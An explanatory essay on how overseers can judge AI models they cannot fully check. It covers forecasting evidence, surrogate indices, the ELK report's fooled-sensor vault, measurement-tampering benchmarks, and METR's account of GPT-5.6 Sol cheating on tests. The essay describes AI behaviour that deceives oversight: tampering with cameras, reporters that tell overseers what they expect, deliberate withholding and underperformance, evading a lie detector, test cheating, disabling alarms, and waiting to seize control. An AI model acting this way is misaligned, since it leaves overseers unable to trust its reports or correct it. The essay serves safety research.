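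*Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) rejects the general claim that evidence always underdetermines theory, arguing that it relies on an impoverished account of induction. Evidence might support one theory over another even when both fit the same data. For instance, a single law that covers moons, tides and falling apples seems better supported than a separate rule for each. This difference in support would help an overseer who could read the rival theories, but a trained network doesn't come with its theory written out.

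Van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism* is the philosophical view closest to the advice to ignore the model's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims for theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning right about everything observable. On his view, accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, so a scientist can use a theory that posits electrons while remaining agnostic about whether they exist. Kyle Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, discusses a formal version of this idea, the "Craigian reduction" of a theory, which is essentially a list of all its observable consequences and nothing else.

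An overseer could treat a model in the same way, but would still need to trust it. A theory is empirically adequate only if it fits every observable event, past, present and future, and the overseer has checked only some of the past ones. The philosopher Gideon Rosen pointed out that current evidence can't favour the hypothesis that a theory fits everything observable over the hypothesis that it fits everything observed so far. Van Fraassen accepts that empirical adequacy goes far beyond what anyone can know at a given time, but defends believing in it as less risky than believing the whole theory.

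Ignoring the theory also makes it harder to choose what to check. Van Fraassen thinks scientists need theories largely because good experiments are difficult to design. Suppose an astronomer has two models and knows that one fits ellipses while the other calculates forces. She can test them on a planet that a third body is pulling off its ellipse, because the models should disagree there. If she knows only that both have predicted well so far, she has to try new situations more or less at random.

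### Would a model use human concepts?

An overseer would have less to worry about if capable models organised their knowledge around the same concepts as people. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that they will, an idea known as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room usually needs only a few summaries, such as its temperature and pressure. If the world determines which summaries are useful, people and very different AI systems should arrive at roughly the same ones. Christiano's "last mile" between having information and reporting it might then be short.

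The orbit experiments offer some support. Both models that Liu and colleagues trained encoded quantities that astronomers had already discovered. But which quantities a model encoded best depended on how many past positions it was given, so the result didn't depend on the world alone. The researchers probed only for human concepts, so they couldn't have found any others.

Vision models provide similar evidence. *NewtPhys* (2026) trained small decoders to estimate physical quantities such as gravity and collisions from the activations of ten general-purpose vision models. The decoders tended to do better on models with stronger visual representations. This suggests that good vision models learn some physics, though they may not represent it the way a physicist would.

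Vafa and colleagues' results with the board game Othello are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They trained five kinds of network on lists of moves, and all five learned to choose legal moves nearly every time. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves exactly right. All five were also worse at telling two boards apart when the boards allowed the same moves. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for pairs that allowed different moves.

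The networks therefore did share a way of grouping positions, but it was more useful for predicting legal moves than for telling who is winning. This test also relied on fine-tuning, so the criticism from Internò and colleagues may apply here too.

Even if Wentworth is right, shared concepts solve only part of the problem. People have learned some unfamiliar concepts from a chess program, so concepts that start out foreign may become shared. But an overseer who shares the model's concept of a compromised computer still doesn't know whether a particular computer is compromised, and a model can follow the instrumental policy as easily with shared concepts as with foreign ones.

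### Outside the tested range

The results showed that the transformer could predict orbits like those in its training data. Because the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, no sequence in them could distinguish a model that accounts for this pull from one that doesn't, but real observations can. In the nineteenth century astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and in 1846 they found Neptune, the planet responsible, close to where calculations based on Newton's law had placed it.

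A better-equipped overseer can extend the tested range in the same way, with more precise instruments, longer records, or experiments such as launching a spacecraft. Each new kind of observation can rule out models that fitted all earlier observations. A situation remains untested if nobody has observed it and the overseer hasn't thought to try it or can't safely create it.

Those situations matter mostly to astronomers when the model predicts planets, but for an AI agent they could include a real opportunity to take control of the computers it runs on. An agent that would never take that opportunity and one that is waiting for it may behave identically in every test that doesn't offer it, in which case a perfect record on those tests doesn't help distinguish them.

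## Forecasts that resolve after the decision

An astronomer can test a model of the planets tonight and again next month, but an overseer judging a thirty-year plan for a city's power grid must approve or reject it before most of its consequences appear. Unlike a person's private thoughts, these consequences will eventually be observable, but perhaps too late to affect the decision or to be used in training the model that proposed the plan.

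Long-range forecasts might still be accessible by transfer from short-range ones, but no language model has been making forecasts for long enough to test this over decades. The nearest evidence comes from human forecasts, and there is little of it, partly because old predictions are hard to score. When the funder Open Philanthropy looked into historical long-range forecasts, it found that many were too vague to mark as true or false. Even when a forecast is precise, the statistics needed to check it may no longer be reliable by the time it comes due.

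### Experts looking 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people long-range forecasting questions in 1988 and asked another 34 people in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last 25-year period ended in 2022. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. Four people in the first group and 11 in the second counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and nine in the second as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists.

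The main measure was the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
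| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always forecast no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear weapons: always forecast the true average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always forecast no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders: always forecast the true average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

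The "true average rate" is hard to beat because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. The weapons experts still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Expertise on borders didn't improve forecasts.

Accuracy also fell much faster on some topics than on others. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the team's reply to commentators, measures how well forecasters told events from non-events, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As the forecast range grew from 5 to 25 years, the weapons experts' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97, while scores on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, attributed this to "causal regularity". A country needs certain well-understood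 things to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. He also gave an example from his own research, on how economic development affects democracy, where the long-range forecast is easier. So the number of years may matter less than whether the same few causes are still at work when the forecast resolves.

This is a small amount of evidence. Only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers, and the experts gave Iran an average of 52%. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They also fitted curves to the scores and extended them past year 25, where the data end. On these curves, the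 weapons experts still do much better than 50-50 guessing after a century, while both groups' border forecasts become no better than guessing soon after 50 years.

Their finding that people tend to underestimate how fast risks build up over time bears more directly on safety. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Most forecasters whose first estimate was at least 10% gave later estimates lower than this formula implies.

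The other finding concerns rare disasters. In 1997 the weapons experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 to the generalists' 0.73. A forecaster's good record on ordinary events is therefore little help to an overseer in judging their estimate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

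### Good forecasts for next year

A natural shortcut is to trust the long-range forecasts of people who predict the near future well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried to gather evidence on this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were experts on threats such as pandemics and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters" with strong records on short-run questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025.

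Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individually they didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

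The largest surprises came from AI. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did. By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

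Participants in the tournament also forecast risks up to 2100. Their accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how high they thought these risks were, so an overseer who picked the most accurate forecasters would find much the same disagreement among them as among everyone else. Nobody yet knows who is right about 2100, so this result doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless over the long run.

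AI forecasters have improved quickly on short-run questions. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in the second half of 2023, GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% every time. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. In October 2025 superforecasters were still slightly ahead of the best language models on it, but newer models may have caught up. A system from the start-up Mantic had come eighth in that summer's Metaculus Cup, competing against people.

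Even a model that won every such contest would have a record only a few years long. It might have won by following the news closely and knowing how often things usually change, which helps less with a question about 2050. A better-equipped overseer could train a model only on text from before, for example, 1990 and score its forecasts for 2015. This would test transfer over 25 years, but the model would have much less text to learn from, and all its forecasts would concern the same stretch of history.

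The political scientist Paul Poast, commenting on Tetlock's work, pointed out that policymakers want to know how an outcome depends on what they do. To choose between two plans for the power grid, an overseer needs a forecast for each, but the city will build only one, so the other forecast never resolves. If the model wrongly predicts that a good plan will fail and the overseer rejects it, no later observation will directly correct the mistake.

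### Estimating nine years from eighteen months

Experimenters often face the same delay. A cancer trial may measure tumour size because survival takes too long to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-run measures, called surrogates, into an estimate of a long-run effect.

Their method needs two sets of data. In the first, an experiment, researchers know who received a treatment (W = 1 or 0) and what happened to the short-run measures S, but not the long-run outcome Y. In the second they know S and Y but not who received the treatment. Both sets include background facts X, such as age. The second set gives the surrogate index, which is the average long-run outcome for people with particular short-run results:

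μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The researchers then calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. If S(1) stands for the short-run results a person would have with the treatment and S(0) for those they would have without it, the estimated long-run effect is

τ = E[μ(S(1), X) − μ(S(0), X)]

In a randomised experiment, this is the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If older records show that each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance, the estimated effect on finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

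This works only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the short-run measures. Formally, W and Y have to be independent once we know S and X. If smaller classes make children more confident, and confidence raises their chance of finishing school without showing up in test scores, the estimate misses that part of the effect. The link between S and Y also has to be the same in both sets of data, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

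"The Surrogate Index" tested its method on a job-training experiment that followed people at four sites in California for nine years. It set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and the records of who had received training at the other three, then estimated Riverside's long-run effect from the remaining data. Employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters were enough to come close to the measured effect. For average employment, the standard error was also 35% smaller than it would have been after waiting for the long-run results, because the index leaves out much of the luck that affects people's jobs in later years. Getting the same precision by waiting would have required about 2.4 times as many participants.

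So the estimate from eighteen months of data matched the nine-year result, but the researchers could confirm this only because someone had collected all nine years of data. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions can't be tested with the two incomplete datasets alone. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in past studies, so that researchers can use them with more confidence in similar studies. Each entry would make a class of long-run effects easier for an overseer to check, but adding it would require waiting once for the full results.

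### Plans chosen for their score

The job-training programme wasn't designed to score well on a surrogate index, but a model could be trained to propose plans that do. The easiest such plans to find may be ones that raise the short-run measures without changing the outcome.

Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. People who are interested in a product click on an informative advertisement for it, and some of them buy. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 viewers click and 20 buy, so each click predicts 0.2 purchases. If a clickbait advertisement then gets 300 clicks from people with no interest in the product, the index predicts 60 purchases, but the true number is close to zero. Clicks predicted purchases at first because interest in the product caused both, but clickbait produces clicks without that interest.

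Adding a second measure, such as the time people spend on the website, reduces the error, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave. Athey and colleagues similarly argue that using several tests can discourage schools from "teaching to the test". An optimiser that has information about the second measure can target that too, for instance with a page that is slow to navigate. Choosing the measures at random, as Saunders's overseer does with library books, would help at least until the model learns which ones are likely to be chosen.

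When a system picks the highest-scoring of many plans, the index tends to overstate that plan's effect, even if no plan was designed to exploit the index. Suppose a system compares 1,000 plans whose true effects follow a bell curve around zero, and the index misjudges each plan by a random error of similar size. Measured in standard deviations of the true effect, the top plan will score about 4.6 on average, but its true effect will average only about 2.3. It is still a good plan in this example, but half of its apparent advantage is error. A system that understands the index and searches for its errors could choose a far worse plan.

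When the assumptions fail, the calculation still correctly estimates the treatment's effect on the index. A model trained on this estimate then learns to raise the index, much like Christiano's company that makes every decision by A/B test. Comparability is also likely to fail, because the older data come from a time when nobody was trying to raise these numbers.

### Decisions that can wait for correction

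Another approach is to let the model act, observe the results when they arrive, and retrain it. In a 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment, Christiano explained that this should be enough when the stakes are low, meaning that no small set of decisions matters very much. People then care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and developers need 30 days to notice and correct a new kind of mistake. The system could make up to 30,000 bad decisions in that time. Over ten years that is less than 1% of its decisions, and if each bad one does little harm, the total harm from that mistake is small too. The developers don't need to predict how the system will behave in new circumstances, because they can keep training it as circumstances change, but they still need a good way to score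 the results.

The longer the harm takes to appear, the more decisions are made before the first correction. With a ten-year delay, all 3.65 million decisions come before it. A decision about a power grid can therefore be high-stakes even though each step in carrying it out is routine.

Irreversible acts undermine the argument more directly. Suppose a flawed model has a 1 in 100,000 chance in each decision of doing something irreversible, such as destroying the only copy of important records. Over 30,000 decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is about 26%. Retraining might prevent the next such act but can't restore the records. The worst case for this approach is an act that leaves people unable to retrain the model. Christiano's definition rules this out by requiring that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. He thought real decisions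 are often high-stakes, and he used the low-stakes case to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of preventing rare disasters.

Harm can also become irreversible gradually. A company might hand over its operations to AI systems in thousands of small steps, each easy to reverse, until none of its employees remembers how to do the work. If the loss becomes visible only at the end, people notice it too late to undo it. Late observation seems to be enough only if people can still respond.

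An overseer can sometimes gain that time by trying a plan in one district before the whole city, keeping backups, or requiring human approval for the few acts that nobody could reverse. These measures all slow the system down, and the last also requires someone to forecast which acts are irreversible.

### Feedback in hindsight

Christiano had already discussed long horizons in a 2016 essay on reward engineering, the problem of choosing rewards that lead an AI system to behave well. Even someone who cares only about human happiness may want a system to support basic science that will improve cancer treatment decades later. A system could in principle learn this from rewards that arrive when the patients recover, but nobody can train a system by trial and error over 40-year episodes. Christiano proposed that the overseer estimate the long-run effects of each action and include them in the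 reward given now. The system then doesn't need to wait 40 years to learn, but it can learn only as much about the long run as the overseer can foresee.

More recent work tries to give the overseer more information before it assigns the reward. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise people on what to buy. If customers rate the advice immediately, training can teach the chatbot to please them by sounding encouraging about a product that lacks a feature they need. They are disappointed only after they buy it. *RLHS* instead simulates what would happen after the conversation and collects the rating once the rater has seen the simulated result. In a later study with real people, chatbots trained this way were more useful to customers and left them more satisfied.

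The simulation here only has to show whether a television has the feature its buyer wanted, which a shop's catalogue can confirm. For the power grid, it would have to show the next thirty years. If that simulated future is wrong, the overseer will still reward plans that do well in it, and the model may learn what the simulation gets wrong long before the real results arrive.

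## The guarded diamond and the sensors that can be fooled

Waiting for results helps only if the results show what happened. But a plan can alter the instruments people use to judge it. The record may then look the same whether the plan succeeded or failed, and waiting longer won't help people tell which happened.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses this as its main example. It was the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Its title, often shortened to ELK, has become the name for the research problem of how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that nobody can see.

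### The vault and the predictor

The report describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of this system is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People rate examples of predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions with predicted footage that this second model rates highly.

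The owner can't follow most of these action sequences, so they have to judge them by the footage. One sequence might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief replace the diamond with a fake or leave the camera showing a false picture. If the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal in every case, the owner rates them all the same.

Adding cameras helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 90% chance of exposing any plan that loses the diamond. Such a plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past all five. But if the system searches through ten million such plans, about 100 will get past all five, and the search can't be used to distinguish these from plans that keep the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues favour having many sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because the owner would have to keep adding more to protect the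 diamond from their own security system.

The owner could also enter the vault and have a jeweller examine the stone. This check is easy and nearly conclusive for one diamond, although it can only reveal a theft after it has happened. Inspection would be much harder in another of the report's examples, a factory so complicated that people can't tell what their AI systems are building there.

### Two reporters with the same score

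To predict the footage correctly after someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations in which people are sure of the answer, for instance because a weak AI system ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in situations that people can't follow.

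To work out what the reporter might learn, they assume that the predictor and the owner both reason with a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. The predictor's variables might record what is at every point in space. The owner might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

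One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, reads the diamond's position from the predictor's variables and checks which of the owner's descriptions fits it. The other, the *human simulator*, is a version of the instrumental policy. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what the owner would conclude from them.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they get the same score. When the camera shows a false picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

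Mistakes in the training data would break the tie in favour of the human simulator, as they do for any instrumental policy. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and training another AI system to point out what they may have missed. Even if this works, it only keeps the two reporters tied.

### Proposals and counterexamples

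The report uses a game to search for a tiebreaker. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a plausible predictor for which the method would produce a bad reporter. One such case is enough to reject the method.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, so they notice nothing. A reporter that imitates the observers gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, gets it right. That reporter would still miss a weakness that depends on physics nobody knows.

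AI assistants could help people learn some of that physics, and iterated amplification is one way to train such assistants. The report assumes that this works as well as anyone could hope, and still finds a counterexample. Learning to predict something may take much less computation than learning to explain it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may need far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With the same amount of computation, the predictor could learn things that people and their assistants don't, and tampering that relied on those things would go unreported. Giving the assistants more computation would shrink this gap, but Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more than training the predictor does.

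Another proposal is that the trainer could penalise reporters that wait for the predicted camera footage before answering. The predictor has to work out whether a robber takes the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show afterwards, so the direct translator can answer earlier than the human simulator, which needs the footage. The breaker replies with a robber who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the robber controls the camera, it is certain that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not that it will be safe. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either fact will sometimes answer before the direct translator and be wrong.

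In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes. One group of proposals compared two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, but the direct translator gives different answers. The trainer could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

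The counterexample is a reporter that randomises its answers. It works out which situations a person would consider compatible with the footage, then chooses one using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. If a person would put the chance of a hidden theft at 1%, this reporter reports a theft in about 1% of such cases, whether or not one happened. Its answers vary as the trainer wanted but contain no information about the diamond.

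Some entrants tried to fix this by rewarding only answers that help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could still pass on useful information in answers that nobody can check. For example, it could make up events on the far side of the moon, using a code that the second system has learned.

Sam Marks's prize-winning proposal was to penalise answers that change suddenly between similar events. Suppose a thief tries to put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. The ninth attempt is just slow enough for the camera to record the screen going up, and the tenth isn't. These two attempts are nearly identical, so the direct translator's answers barely change, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". But the trainer has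 to measure how similar two events are by comparing the predictor's internal states. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" makes a small change to its state but a large change to its beliefs, so the direct translator's answers would also change suddenly.

These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but they don't show how often training would produce such a predictor. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

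### Questions people already understand

Christiano and colleagues ask the reporter to answer only questions that people already understand, and only where the right answer would be clear to someone who knew what had happened. They call this *narrow elicitation*. It doesn't require the reporter to explain everything the predictor knows.

Their most exotic example involves tiny machines in a man's brain. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7". If the machines slightly influenced his choice, the reporter may still call it random, because people have no better explanation for such choices. Alice then asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". People would explain this answer by saying that he learned it at school and remembers it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers and now produces his answers, that explanation is false. The reporter must not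 confirm it, but doesn't need to describe the machine.

This may be enough for safety if AI systems follow Christiano's fallback of keeping people safe so that they can decide harder questions later. The report sketches a chain of decisions. A person today chooses which possible version of themselves tomorrow they would most trust to decide, that version chooses the next, and so on. Each choice depends mostly on ordinary facts about the next 24 hours, such as whether the person has eaten and whether anyone has hurt them. This partly answers Christiano's earlier worry that what people value depends on facts about the distant future.

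It doesn't deal with influence too subtle to show up on any one day. In one example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The report tentatively suggests comparing this person with versions of them who saw other advertisements. If nearly all of those versions dislike the paperclip plan, the AI system shouldn't treat it as what the person really wants.

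But the unusual version isn't always the one that has gone wrong. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, sane people breathing normal air would be the unusual ones. The AI system would also have to answer questions about events that never happened, which may be harder than the original problem. Narrow elicitation greatly reduces what an overseer needs to know, but it doesn't remove this difficulty.

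### What the words refer to

A reporter can also fail without imitating anyone. Its words can stand for any parts of the predictor's state as long as its answers match the approved ones, because that match is all the trainer checks. There is a similar freedom in first-order logic, a standard formal language. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every consistent set of sentences in it is true under some interpretation of its words.

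For instance, let *a* be the predictor's estimate that a diamond is on the pedestal, and *b* its estimate that the recording will show one. If *a* and *b* agree in every training example, the reporter can use either as the meaning of "the diamond is there", and all the approved answers will be true. A reporter that uses *b* translates consistently, but it will report that a stolen diamond is safe if the predictor expects the recording to show one. A preference for simple translations would rule out one in which "diamond" means "egg", but it wouldn't necessarily favour *a* over *b*.

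One possible remedy is to train the reporter on the findings of researchers who study what the parts of a network represent. They could follow each concept from its first appearance in training, when the network is still relatively easy to understand. This would give the trainer evidence other than the answers. However, researchers have only partly developed the skills this requires, and the reporter would learn their mistakes too.

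Choosing the right meaning also assumes that the word refers to something real, which Wentworth questions in *The Pointers Problem*. Like Christiano, he holds that people care about how things really are and not just how they look. But the things they value are parts of their own picture of the world, and that picture may be wrong. For example, a person might care about the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that adopts this person's picture will make bad predictions, but a more accurate picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost.

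Wentworth uses *u* to mean how good the world is by a person's own values. People never observe *u* directly, only their estimate of it, E[*u*]. In his main example, an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include mass graves. The system may then learn to prefer worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news, because this raises E[*u*] without raising *u*.

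Abram Demski replied that researchers shouldn't impose a general rule for matching people's concepts to an AI system's. People already have ways of coping when something they value turns out not to exist, and he thinks an AI system should learn which of those ways they endorse.

Narrow elicitation avoids most of this by asking only about things that clearly exist, such as diamonds. The report treats *miasma*, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, as a borderline case. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, the reporter may answer that miasma was present, because people used that word for whatever causes such outbreaks, but if someone poisoned them, it should answer that there was none.

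A developer can correct for some of human evaluators' mistaken beliefs if it knows what they are. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the example of an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows they thought the hand had grasped the ball can treat their approval as approval of grasping, and reward grasping from then on.

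Lang and Forré assume that people rate behaviour by adding up how much they like each feature they believe it has. If someone always believes that the hand both grasped and lifted the ball, a rating of 5 shows only that grasping and lifting are worth 5 together. This matters if the hand can do one without the other. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs across everything they see vary enough to cover the combinations that can occur. A developer can then work out what the person wants, but still needs a way to find out whether the hand grasped the ball.

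### Testing for tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a test for language models. *Measurement tampering* means making several measurements show a good result that didn't happen. In one of the paper's four datasets, each example is a short program in which a vault starts with a diamond, and a robber and a protector then take turns acting. Three measurements follow: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description mentions a diamond. When all three indicate a diamond, the example is a "real positive" if the diamond is there and a "fake positive" if it is gone.

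The training data include 5,000 simple programs in which the measurements are always right. Another 20,000 harder programs include about 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones, with no labels to show which is which. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models can easily learn to tell real positives from fake ones when trained on the true labels. Without them, the methods that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

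Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so their test doesn't show how a model would behave if it were hiding something. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, came closer to testing this by training a large model to report the easy security flaws it finds in computer code but not the hard ones. A smaller language model, acting as the overseer, could find about 91% of the easy flaws but only 8% of the hard ones. Before training, the larger model found about 98% and 71%, respectively.

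Earlier researchers had also made models that deliberately underperform. Van der Weij and colleagues (2025), for example, instructed a model to hold back. When Finke and colleagues recreated such a model, repeated questioning drew out some of what it was withholding, and further training undid the behaviour. Their own strongest model resisted extraction substantially better overall than earlier ones, though they warn that new extraction methods may succeed.

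Finke and colleagues knew that every code sample contained a flaw, so when a model reported none, they could tell it was withholding something. An overseer checking unfamiliar code couldn't tell, because the model would also report nothing if the code had no flaws. A stronger checking model would help by finding some of the hard flaws itself, leaving fewer that the larger model could safely hide. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to detect withheld knowledge from a model's internal state, but also reports a model trained to evade detection.

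Good results on a fixed set of tests can be just as uninformative. In an experiment from *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), an altered AI system made the same decisions as the original on every test in the ordinary suite, so every evaluator of its outputs accepted it. But it gave harmful outputs on 81% of 58 inputs of a kind the suite didn't include.

### Three time horizons for one model

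METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into a similar problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

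METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
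|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

In a simplified example, a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on the other four. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a time horizon below 20 hours. Counting it as success gives a rate of 70% and a time horizon above 20 hours. Discarding those four attempts leaves three successes out of six, or exactly 50%.

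A score records that an automatic check accepted the model's work. This usually means that the work does what the task asked for, but a model can also get the score by cheating. A time horizon depends on whether the model could have completed the task honestly, which no score records. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that it couldn't have. Discarding those attempts assumes, roughly, that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

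METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. Better evidence would require fixing the tests and rerunning them, and METR would still have to recognise any new kind of cheating. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

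METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more serious misbehaviour. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

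## The plans of the agents that attacked Hugging Face

An overseer who knew what an agent was planning could stop it before it did harm. To show why such plans are hard to detect, Christiano describes an AI system that defends a computer network. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, because traffic that looks innocent can do a lot of damage. The AI has learned from far more data than a person could study, so it may recognise what an attacker is preparing to do when its overseer doesn't. If the overseer rewards the AI whenever no attack seems to have happened, it may learn to disable the alarms instead of stopping the attacker.

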